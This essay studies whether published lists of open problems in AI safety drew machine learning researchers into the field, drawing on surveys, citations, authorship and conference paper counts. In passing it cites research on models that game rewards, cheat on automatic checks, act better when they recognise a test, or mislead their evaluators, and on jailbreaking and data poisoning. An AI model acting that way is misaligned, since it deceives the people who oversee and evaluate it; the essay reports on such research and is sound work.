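In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study that gives some evidence of which framing appeals to readers, which the papers themselves can't show. The participants were 28 researchers from a random selection of authors at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Each read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The organisers chose fairly short introductions, mostly aimed at machine learning researchers.

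The first part of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor and co-author of both earlier lists, ranked first overall. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, who studies language models, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's talk was sixth and an essay by Ajeya Cotra was seventh. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked for Open Philanthropy.

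The participants' complaints fit this order. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. Some objected to the focus on existential risk or an emphasis on fear, and asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates concluded that material popular with people already worried about AI may not work well for machine learning researchers. Among other things, Gates recommended more collections of problems that these researchers could start on immediately.

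The papers of 2023 and 2024 are close to what Gates and Burns called for. But their study did not test any open-problem paper, although the lists of 2016 and 2021 were available. All eight items tested were essays, posts or talks that introduced the subject or argued for its importance. Readers who enjoy a well-written essay by a colleague may not find a list of 200 questions useful.

The study has other weaknesses. Participants rated a talk by one of the organisers, and some may have been kinder to it for that reason. People who agree to go through eight introductions to AI safety are also probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. And the popular items were generally more technical than the unpopular ones, were mostly by machine learning researchers, and tended to say less about catastrophe. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, though Christiano's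 low place suggests that having a machine learning researcher as the author was not enough to make an item popular.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum made the more basic objection that the ratings measured whether people liked an item, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it convinced them to take the risks of AI seriously. An article unrelated to those risks could have won. The commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on them, mostly in part of its last post. This objection seems right, and the ratings are an even weaker measure of recruitment, because people can accept an argument completely and still carry on with their existing research.

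### What AI experts knew, and whether reading changed their minds

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether short readings changed people's opinions. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 experts took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

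Before the reading, participants said how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share of participants who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems when checking them is costly or difficult) | 58% | 63% |
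| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seeking the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the data) | 43% | 26% |
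| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% | 44% |

Of the experts in the paper, 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

Scalable oversight is one of the five problems on the 2016 list, yet some eight years after the list was published, nearly two-thirds of the academics in the sample knew at most the name. The list may have made safety respectable in machine learning, but evidently not all of its vocabulary became common knowledge there. The gap should not be exaggerated, though, because many of the same academics were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, which are standard textbook material, and some may have worked on scalable oversight under another name.

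Field found that people who knew less about safety tended to worry less. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, papers that explain the basic ideas might well attract more people to the research.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that experts overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may lead people to read about safety, instead of the reverse. The safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, could also have produced part of the pattern.

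The reading experiment fits the suggestion less well. Each participant received one of four short texts at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth, an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a comparison. One of the warnings was the essay by Stuart Russell that Gates and Burns had also used, and readers found it the most plausible of the four. But none of the texts clearly changed anyone's views, and the emotional account of the near future had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. It still supports the objection to the earlier study, since readers can approve of a text without changing their views much.

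About 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that people generally overstate the risks. The response rate was about 10%, so these figures may reflect the views of the kind of expert who answers such a survey more than those of experts in general.

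### More researchers, or more relevant research?

A mainstream framing may attract more people but lead them to problems that have little to do with the most severe risks. If a list never mentions those risks, its readers have no reason to prefer the problems related to them. But if it explains the risks at length, most machine learning researchers may stop reading on the first page.

Amodei and colleagues thought they could largely avoid this trade-off. They expected practical problems with current methods to become more important as systems grew more powerful, so work on these problems would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Reward hacking supports their case, since it is now a common fault in training the most advanced models.

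Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, turned out less well. By 2021 it was one of the ten most popular topics at leading conferences, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. But most of the work assumed a simplified attacker who can change an image only by some δ whose size, ‖δ‖ₚ, is below a small limit. Real attackers don't face this limit. Someone writing malware, for example, only has to get it past the detector, however strange the file looks. The simplified problem was easy to state and measure, and many researchers worked on it while more realistic attacks got less attention.

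The 2021 list is written for both kinds of reader. Its main text has little that would put off a sceptic. An appendix after the references rates 12 problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance means how directly progress on a problem would reduce the risk of catastrophes, especially permanent ones. Five problems, including detecting unusual inputs and finding hidden functions in a model, get the highest rating for importance.

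Those five problems average 2.2 on tractability, compared with 2.0 for the other seven, so the ratings show no trade-off between importance and tractability. Detecting unusual inputs gets the highest rating on both scales. By these ratings, newcomers would lose little by starting with a practical problem, as long as someone told them which ones mattered most. But the ratings are rough judgements by the people who chose the 12 problems. They chose them partly because they were ready for research, which would have excluded important problems that nobody knew how to start on.

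Hendrycks and colleagues advise that popular problems with obvious next steps may suit newcomers better than problems that are stuck for lack of ideas. That is sensible advice for a first project. However, none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out whether newcomers move on to something more important after a few years, with better skills and more contacts, or stay with their first topic for an entire career.

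Mentioning severe risks openly probably has fewer drawbacks now than when Gates and Burns did their study, around the time that ChatGPT appeared. Their participants objected to speculation and asked for evidence. Much more evidence is now available, including experiments in which models cheat on automatic checks or behave better when they recognise a test. A new list could start from results like these and explain how they bear on the worst outcomes. Whoever writes it could also send it out with two introductions, one that discusses catastrophe and one that doesn't, and compare what the two groups of readers are working on a year later.

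## Who wrote the papers, who cites them and how long their problems last

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence is the public record. Title pages show who wrote each paper, and citations show who mentioned it later.

| Authors | 2016 list | 2021 list | 2023 paper on RLHF | 2024 agenda | 2025 interpretability review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At universities | 2 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 9 |
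| At AI companies and laboratories | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| At other organisations, or independent | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 32 | 42 | 29 |

University researchers wrote almost all of the 2023 and 2024 papers, but more than two-thirds of the review's authors worked outside universities, six of them at Apollo Research. None of the 2023 paper's authors worked for a company that trained chatbots with RLHF. They were describing a largely commercial method from the outside, which may be one reason they asked companies to disclose so much.

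The 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers list 103 names in total, belonging to 94 different people. Stephen Casper co-wrote all three. Six others (Usman Anwar, Peter Hase, Tomasz Korbak, David Krueger, Lauro Langosco and Javier Rando) co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers, and Eric Michaud co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers. None of the eight people who wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists co-wrote any of these three papers.

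The academics on each paper were not necessarily new to the field, despite the small overlap between the author lists. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes David Krueger's work as focused on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Its profile of him also lists a paper from early 2023 on the harms of increasingly independent algorithms. That paper's 22 authors include Krueger, Langosco, two others who later joined the 2024 agenda and two who joined the 2023 paper. Of the 29 university-based authors on the 2023 paper, 22 were at MIT, Berkeley, Cambridge, Harvard or ETH Zurich.

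The 2025 review is the clearest case of a paper written by people already in the field. In their announcement, Sharkey and colleagues describe themselves as about 30 mechanistic interpretability researchers from 18 organisations, so their authorship is not evidence that the paper brought anyone into the field.

### One author's career

Casper's career shows how much the recent papers depend on a few committed people. When The Harvard Crimson (2020) profiled him in December 2020, he was already studying AI safety and hoped to start graduate school the following year. This was nine months before the 2021 list appeared and more than two years before the first of the three later papers. The 2016 list may have influenced him, but nothing in the profile indicates that it did.

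Stephen Casper has kept writing papers of this kind. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as third author of the 2025 TMLR paper on technical AI governance by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. Five of its 33 authors also worked on the 2024 agenda. A later copy of his dblp record, *Stephen Casper*, adds a 2026 paper on open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He is the first of its 22 authors, who include Dan Hendrycks, first author of the 2021 list. Casper is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School. According to his staff profile there, *Stephen Casper*, he was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus.

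He also supervises newcomers through MATS, the mentoring programme that Jiaxin Wen attended, where he offers more than two hours of individual meetings a week. Anyone he recruited through mentoring would probably cite the papers he co-wrote, and those citations would make it look as if the papers had drawn them into the field.

### Does helping to write a list count as recruitment?

Writing part of a list of open problems takes far more effort than reading one, so a paper with many authors could draw some of them into the field. The 2024 agenda is the best place to look for this effect, because its authors came from several disciplines. BuzzRobot's *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging*, the notice for an online talk by Anwar, lists these as language processing, machine learning, AI safety and AI ethics.

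Anwar and colleagues mark 14 people on their title page as major contributors and 16 as advisers. Most of the senior academics were advisers, which could mean anything from shaping a chapter to commenting on a draft. The six people in the table below are known mainly for work in other areas, so they are among those most likely to be outsiders.

| Academic | Main subject | Role in the agenda | Earlier work on safety or a nearby topic |
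|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | Economics | Major contribution | A 2022 paper with Avital Balwit on whose goals an aligned AI should serve |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Measuring machine intelligence | Major contribution | A 2019 workshop on AI safety, which he helped to organise |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Advisory | A 2023 essay on how AI systems could go rogue |
| Danqi Chen | Language processing | Advisory | A 2023 paper on jailbreaking open models |
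| Yejin Choi | Language and common sense | Advisory | A 2021 paper on training a model to make moral judgements |
| He He | Language processing | Advisory | A 2022 paper on models that game their rewards when generating text |

All six had worked on safety, or something close to it, before the agenda appeared in April 2024. Choi is the most doubtful case, since her 2021 paper was about machine ethics. Six people chosen for their reputations can't represent all 42 authors, but if the agenda had brought established professors into safety research, they would probably be among these six.

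He He's 2022 paper was essentially about reward hacking, though it did not use the term, so she was working on a safety problem before the agenda came out. Without that earlier record, the dates could suggest that working on the agenda had drawn her into safety research, because five months after its release she co-wrote the study by Wen and colleagues on models that mislead their evaluators. Samuel Bowman, her colleague at New York University, also co-wrote that study, and an invitation from him would explain her involvement just as well.

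Contributors could also join without changing subject, as Rando did with data poisoning. Abulhair Saparov, the agenda's second author, had published a paper with He in 2022 on how language models reason, and the agenda has a chapter on reasoning. For such people, the agenda described their existing work as safety research. This could still have been useful if it led them to choose different questions later, which one could test by comparing their later papers with those of people who declined an invitation to contribute.

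### What a citation count can show

The 2016 list has had seven more years to collect citations than the 2023 paper, so their totals are not comparable. Dividing each total by the paper's age helps, but not enough, because if the number of safety papers published each year doubles, a list can collect twice as many citations a year without becoming more influential. It would be fairer to compare each paper with others released in the same month on the same subject.

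Casper co-wrote all three recent papers, so his citation total sets a rough upper limit on theirs. Shortly before Casper started at Harvard, the podcast host Liron Shapira credited him with 61 papers, 5,000 citations and an h-index of 28, meaning that 28 of his papers had at least 28 citations each. If the three open-problem papers are among those 28, the other 25 had at least 25 × 28 = 700 citations, which leaves at most about 4,300 for the three together.

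Rankings also depend on who decides what counts as safety research. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ranked safety papers by citations for each year. One commenter objected that it included AugMix, a paper on image recognition, but left out "Common Corruptions", a similar paper from the same year. The commenter said the omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 ranking. The commenter thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and suspected that this kind of bias worked against doctoral students in particular. If so, such a database would be a poor tool for finding newcomers.

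Even an accurate citation count combines citations made for very different reasons. An author may cite a list of open problems because it prompted their project, and only citations of this kind have much to do with recruiting newcomers. An author may also cite a list in the first paragraph to show that a problem matters, to credit the source of a term or to argue against it.

Some citations offer less support than they appear to. Casper and colleagues cite the 2016 list twice in their section on human feedback. They rightly credit it with the idea of scalable oversight, but they also cite it beside the claim that flattery of users can get worse as models grow. With no chatbots to measure, the 2016 list could offer at most a general warning that more complex agents would find more ways to game their rewards.

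Researchers also have a personal interest in being cited. In the comments on *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a researcher pointed out that the survey, which covers more than 250 papers, was missing several key citations, including the researcher's own contributions to RLHF. The authors thanked the researcher and said they would consider adding the papers. Citations added in this way are not evidence about newcomers.

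The table below gives a small sample of works that cite one of the lists, plus one that might have been expected to.

| Work | List | How its authors use the list |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | 2016 | As the source of a term, and as loose support for a claim |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2016 and 2021 | As earlier collections to build on, with the complaint that they miss problems specific to language models |
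| Raji and Dobbe | 2016 | As the target of their criticism |
| Lang and colleagues | 2023 | As a review that briefly discusses their problem |
| Wen and colleagues | 2023 | As the source of a concern that they set out to test |
| Souly and colleagues | 2024 | No citation, although Rando contributed to both papers |

Of the five citing works, only the one by Wen and colleagues suggests that a list shaped the research question, and none identifies a researcher who entered the field because of a list. The sample is not random, since most of these works have unusually close links to the lists, and it is too small to prove much. Even if 45% of all citing papers came from people the lists had recruited, a random sample of five would include none of those papers about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If a random sample of 100 papers included none, the same reasoning would put the share below about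 3%. Someone would also have to ask the authors how they came to their topics, because published papers rarely explain this.

### A year and a half

The best first-hand account of a list helping newcomers is about Neel Nanda's 200 problems, not one of the long papers. In 2024 Apollo Research's interpretability team published project ideas it had no time to pursue, and wrote that lists like Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". The team added that Nanda's list was over a year and a half old and that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier.

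The team members had good reason to know, since they worked in the same small field and had probably met people who had used the list. But they gave no names or numbers, and a list can help people who are trying to enter a field without having given them the idea of entering it. The second half of the remark is more reliable, because they were judging the state of their own subject.

Apollo Research labelled each project with the name of whoever had suggested it and invited readers to get in touch, so beginners could ask a specific person whether an idea was still worth trying. The team also warned that some ideas were vague and that not every member considered each one a high priority.

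The new list also became dated quickly. Many of its projects aimed to improve sparse autoencoders and related tools, for example by finding better starting values for training or building public benchmarks. Within a year, Google DeepMind had made this research a lower priority, and other researchers had built a benchmark. A student who spent that year on starting values would have learned a lot about training networks but might have struggled to interest a leading team in the result.

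Problems can go out of date because somebody solves them, as with the request for a benchmark, or because researchers lose confidence in the method. Developers may also change how they train their models, as happened when automatic checks replaced human ratings for many tasks. Broad problems tend to last longer. Reward hacking was on the 2016 list and is still a serious concern ten years later, but a student would need a narrower problem to start work. Lists that give beginners more specific tasks probably need replacing sooner.

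Casper and colleagues expected this and wrote that people should invest in the work even as later developments overtook specific technical claims. But the usual route to academic readers is slow. Casper's group released the paper in July 2023, published it in TMLR that December and presented it as a poster in April 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Any outside academic who first saw it there was reading a 21-month-old list. Nanda's list was newer than that when Apollo Research called it out of date.

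A paper also doesn't change after publication, while a mentor can offer different projects to each new group of students. Authors could partly make up for this by keeping an online version of their list and noting when someone last checked each problem. Nanda's list has a browsable version with columns for finished and current work, which shows that this is practical if someone is willing to maintain it.

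### New rules at arXiv

All three papers first reached most readers through arXiv, the website where AI researchers usually post papers before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Moderators were receiving too many of these papers, and a good number were written largely by AI.

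This rule could easily apply to open-problem papers, since Casper and colleagues call theirs a survey and Sharkey and colleagues call theirs a review. TMLR published the three papers five to eight months after their first release. If a beginner's problem stays fresh for about 18 months, a delay of that length would use up from just over a quarter to nearly half of that time.

The effect on the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues could have been even greater. Google's publication page still describes it as a preprint and names no journal or conference. Amodei and colleagues might have argued that it was original research. If the moderators had disagreed, the paper would have needed a journal willing to take it, at a time when many machine learning researchers did not regard safety as a proper subject.

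In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit matters much less for open-problem papers, because one of 42 authors can submit for all of them. It could even favour large joint papers over many small ones.

Authors can still post a list on their own website, on a forum or on OpenReview, where TMLR reviews papers publicly. Readers who already follow safety research would find it there. Academics outside the field are the most likely to miss it, since they may see only what arXiv sends them in their own subject.

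### What is a beginner's problem now?

AI agents can now do much of the research work that someone can specify precisely. This complicates lists of starter problems, because a good starter problem has a clear task, an experiment that needs few resources and a result that is easy to measure, which also makes it easy to give to an agent.

In one of the ideas from Apollo Research, for example, Lucius Bushnaq suggested taking a tiny language model trained on children's stories, writing ordinary Python code for every pattern researchers could find inside it, and testing whether the code performed as well as the model. In 2024 this would have taken a student months. Now an agent could write the code, run the comparison and try again whenever the score fell short. Sharkey and colleagues expected some of this, since their review has a section on automating interpretability research.

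The project may still be worth doing as an exercise. Students learn to test explanations by testing them, just as they learn to prove theorems by proving some that mathematicians settled long ago. But a list should make clear which problems are for practice and which would add to knowledge if solved. Nanda's difficulty labels don't make that distinction, though many of his problems didn't need it in 2023.

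The dissertation-sized questions in the 2024 agenda also take less work now. A student with good agents might finish the programming and analysis for one of them in weeks. But students would still have to pay for computing power, and the main poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues would be far beyond most students' budgets. Studies like the one by Wen and colleagues would also still need human participants. A list written today would be more useful if it gave the computing power likely to be needed, the number of participants and any special access required.

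Checking published results, as Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri did with Wen's reading experiment, is another reasonable place to start. Beginners can do this work because the original paper supplies the question and the method. There will also be more results to check as agents produce more research. Agents are getting better at finding errors too, so beginners may not keep this advantage. But students who have traced a surprising result back to a faulty line of code will be better judges of what an agent tells them.

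Some projects depend on working with people or institutions. On his MATS page, Casper offers work on technical ambiguities and loopholes in AI laws, and writes that governments are looking for help from machine learning researchers. An agent can compare a law's wording with what current tests can measure, but regulators also need somebody to explain the gap in a meeting and take responsibility for the advice. Similarly, answering the agenda's question about giving affected groups a say in governance requires help from people in those groups.

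A company could give all 214 questions in the 2024 agenda to a team of AI agents and publish the best results, and research on the list would grow without a single newcomer. Anyone writing a new list would have to decide whether they mainly want answers or more people who understand the problems, since the two aims may now call for different lists.

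## What conference records show about researchers from outside

Conference proceedings are better than citations for finding newcomers because they include researchers who never mention a list of open problems. In 2026 one team had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Share | What came out that year |
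|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | The second list (September) |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | The paper on RLHF and the open model Llama 2 (both July) |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | The agenda of 18 challenges (April) |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | The interpretability review (January) |
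| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | |

The last row covers only ICLR and ICML, because the team finished before that year's NeurIPS. The model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of five classes: safety of advanced systems, truthfulness, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

The team admits that the boundaries between these classes are fuzzy. A paper on why chatbots make things up, for instance, could count as truthfulness or as safety. Labelling mistakes matter most in the early years. If the model had wrongly labelled one paper in 300 as safety, that would account for all nine safety papers in 2019, but only about 40 of the 999 in 2026. The 25-fold rise in safety's share is therefore rough, though error could hardly explain the growth since 2023. The count also leaves out rejected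 papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same pattern in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them on ethics and society. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts overlap, since both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and both relied on language models to read titles and abstracts. But their definitions of safety differed, so the wording of one definition is unlikely to have produced the jump in 2024.

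### Papers with no visible tie to the safety field

The 2026 count also included a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had at least one of these names as an affiliation or in an acknowledgement.

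In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a tie to a dedicated safety organisation. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. Papers without such a tie rose from four to 804, and this increase accounted for about 85% of the growth. The team concluded that most of the field's growth was coming from researchers outside these organisations.

One paper more or less would change the 2019 percentage by 11 points, but the decline doesn't depend on that year alone, since about a third of all the safety papers from before 2026 had a tie. The 2026 figure is fairly reliable. The team could not retrieve 45 of that year's papers, and it estimates that its search misses about 10% of ties. Even if all 45 papers had ties, correcting for both would raise the share only to about 21%.

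However, a paper with no tracked tie may still have experienced safety researchers among its authors. An outside academic is one with no earlier safety publications, but the search looked at each paper on its own and did not check for earlier work. A professor who had worked on alignment for ten years would look like an outsider if the team's list left out their university group and the paper thanked no listed funder. A former MATS participant who had gone back to a doctorate and did not mention the programme would look like one too. Authors at a company missing from the list would also have no tracked tie, but they are not academics.

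Some authors may not think of their work as safety research. Alignment training is the second-largest topic, with 457 papers, and presumably includes many methods for making chatbots follow instructions better. A researcher who moved from one such method to another may have changed the terms they use more than the subject they study.

The opposite error is also possible, because papers with a tie can have newcomers among their authors. MATS, which trains new researchers, led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers but led only 42, and the team notes that company researchers often mentor or co-write work led by others.

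Someone could get a better estimate by taking 100 of the 804 untied papers at random and looking up what their authors had published before. If 30 of the 100 came entirely from academics with no earlier safety work, the true number among the 804 would probably be between about 170 and 310.

### How many new authors to expect anyway

Any growing field has many new authors, so a high proportion of them in safety would not by itself be evidence that a list had attracted them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, provide a useful baseline for computer science. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers in a year is

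P = A × Q

where A is the number of people who published and Q is the average credit per person. On arXiv, the number of computer science authors rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025, while the average credit stayed at about half a paper. The number of papers therefore roughly doubled because the number of authors did.

About two-thirds of the 2025 authors had first posted a computer science paper on arXiv after 2021. These new entrants published less than the others and, by Li and colleagues' figures, earned about 44% of the credit for that year's papers. An area of safety research where two-thirds of authors had arrived after 2021 would have no larger a share of new entrants than computer science as a whole.

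Roughly three-quarters of the researchers who first appeared on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. Among those who had published only in other subjects, nearly three-quarters came from engineering or from the life sciences and medicine. People with no computer science background are among the fastest-growing groups of entrants, so academics from other disciplines have been moving into computer science in large numbers without a list of safety problems to attract them.

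The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew much faster than this baseline, rising 24-fold from 31 in 2021 to 744 in 2025. The few people who wrote the 2021 papers can't have written most of the 2025 ones, so many researchers must have moved into the area from elsewhere. A fair test of whether safety drew more of its authors from other disciplines would compare it with topics that grew as quickly, such as reasoning in language models.

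Li and colleagues also found that people publishing in computer science for the first time were 19 percentage points more likely to publish in the field again within three years if they had an experienced co-author. Based on their figures, the return rates were about 71% with such a co-author and 52% without. Stronger students may find experienced co-authors more easily, which could explain the gap. Still, it suggests that a list of open problems is more likely to produce researchers who stay in the field if its readers can also find someone to work with.

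### Were the lists early enough to cause the growth?

Three years after the 2016 list came out, the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in total. That count probably understates the list's influence, because the classifier may have put work on distributional shift and safe exploration under reliability. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a broader definition of safety to review 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. They found that publications had grown since 2016, which they assume was partly due to the spread of deep learning. Because the list appeared while deep learning was spreading, the timing of the increase can't distinguish the effect of one from the other.

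After the 2021 list came out, the number of safety papers rose modestly, from 31 that year to 101 in 2023. Safety's share of accepted papers then nearly tripled in 2024. Anwar and colleagues released their agenda in April of that year, after the deadlines for ICLR and ICML and only about five weeks before the one for NeurIPS, so it can't have caused much of that jump. The 2023 paper on RLHF is a slightly more likely cause, because authors could have read it before all three deadlines, but it covers a single training method and came out only two months before ICLR's deadline.

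Safety's share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024 and by about two points in each of the next two years, so there is no sign that growth sped up after the agenda came out, though the agenda might have helped sustain it. The 2025 interpretability review came too late to start the trend in its field, because interpretability was already the largest safety topic at these conferences by 2023.

The release of ChatGPT fits the timing much better. It came in November 2022, which gave researchers about a year to start projects and submit them to 2024 conferences. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) reports a sharp increase in papers about language models after ChatGPT's release, while other machine learning papers increased only modestly and a comparison group from outside machine learning hardly changed. According to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research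 on the limitations of language models, 75% of papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, were about these models by late 2024. One in three papers on language models dealt with their limitations.

Growth in language model research could increase the amount of safety research even if researchers who study language models are no more likely to choose a safety problem than before. Suppose a tenth of papers on language models concern safety. If that fraction stays the same while papers on language models grow from 10% to 60% of a conference, safety's share rises from 1% to 6%.

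Open models are another possible cause. Academics can't examine ChatGPT's internal workings, but after Meta released its Llama models in 2023, they could study and retrain a fairly capable chatbot. This helped research on interpretability, jailbreaking and fine-tuning, which are all common topics in the count.

The effect of money on this growth is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten, so direct grants can explain only a small part of the growth. But some students may choose safety topics in the hope of a job at an AI company, which acknowledgements would not show.

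The growth of ICLR and ICML explains little of the rise in safety papers they accepted. If safety papers had kept their 2023 share of acceptances, the two conferences would have accepted about 180 of them in 2026 instead of 999.

### Comparing listed topics with similar unlisted ones

ChatGPT probably increased interest in many problems with language models, listed or not. If the listed topics grew more than the unlisted ones, the list could have caused the difference.

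Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, used this approach to study scientific prizes. They matched each topic associated with a prize to five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. They then measured the gap in each year after the prize:

Δ = log(Y) − log(Y′)

Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were attracting 37% more new researchers than the average for the matched topics (a difference of 0.313 in natural logarithms). Almost half of these new researchers were publishing for the first time. In a subsample with records of US government health grants, differences in funding did not explain the extra growth.

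To apply the method to a list of open problems, suppose that the number of papers per year rises from 20 to 60 on a listed topic and from 20 to 50 on matched topics. The listed topic then has 20% more papers than the 50 one would expect without the list, so the list might explain at most ten of the 40 additional papers.

The 2024 agenda would be hard to test in this way because it covers so much that few language model topics are left for comparison. Anwar and colleagues also favoured problems that were ready for research and relevant to current models, which were likely to grow anyway. Matching topics by their earlier growth would remove some of this bias, but not the part that comes from good judgement about which topics would grow. Jin and colleagues face a similar problem, since prize committees may recognise promising topics. They describe their results as statistical associations, not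 as proof that prizes cause growth.

A study of the lists could compare individual questions on the agenda, such as how to trace a model's output back to its training data, with similar questions it left out. Monthly preprint counts would be better than yearly conference totals, because ChatGPT and the agenda came out only 17 months apart. The study should also count people who had not published on safety before, since established researchers moving between safety topics could produce the same rise in papers.

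### Growth went mostly to crowded topics

Without such a study, the topic counts can at least show whether new work went to neglected problems. Krueger and Anwar complained in 2024 that researchers were clustering around mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and jailbreaking. The closest topics in the 2026 count are interpretability with 657 papers, scalable oversight with 164 and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) with 286. Together they make up 48% of all safety papers.

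The count has no separate topic for training-data attribution, data poisoning or the removal of unknown capabilities, the neglected problems that Krueger and Anwar named. Papers on them must be scattered among other topics, so someone would have to search the full list of papers to find out whether these problems attracted more work.

Older ratings allow a clearer comparison. Hendrycks rated 12 problems for neglectedness on the 2021 list's three-point scale, where three means that hardly anyone was working on a problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) presents the ratings in a table and calls them rough estimates.

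| Problem rated in 2022 | Neglectedness | Nearest topic in the 2026 count | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | Interpretability | 657 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 | Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Honest AI | 3 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Power aversion | 3 | None | Unknown |

The count includes 955 papers on the two problems that Hendrycks considered crowded, and 79 on the two neglected problems that closely match one of its categories. He expected honesty to become less neglected soon because it would be easy to interest machine learning researchers in it. He was partly right, since papers on scheming and deception have appeared where there were almost none before. The classifier may also have put some work on honesty under truthfulness.

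Only 26 of the papers counted, about 1%, are about policy and governance, although 83 of the 2024 agenda's 214 questions are sociotechnical. This does little to show whether people took up those questions. Lawyers and political scientists rarely publish at machine learning conferences, so the count would miss most of the people who might have responded.

### The divide between safety and ethics research

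The sociotechnical chapters might also appeal to researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as discrimination, privacy and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025. Based on their keywords, 2,874 of these were only about safety, 2,959 were only about ethics and 609 were about both.

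In their network, which links people who have written a paper together, 83.1% of links stayed within one group. The rate was 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links connecting two safety researchers, 36 connecting two ethics researchers and 17 crossing between the groups. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of the links would have crossed.

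That breakdown has no separate category for people who work on both subjects, yet 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The calculation must have either excluded them or assigned them to one side. The divide, though real, is therefore probably less sharp than it appears from the headline figure.

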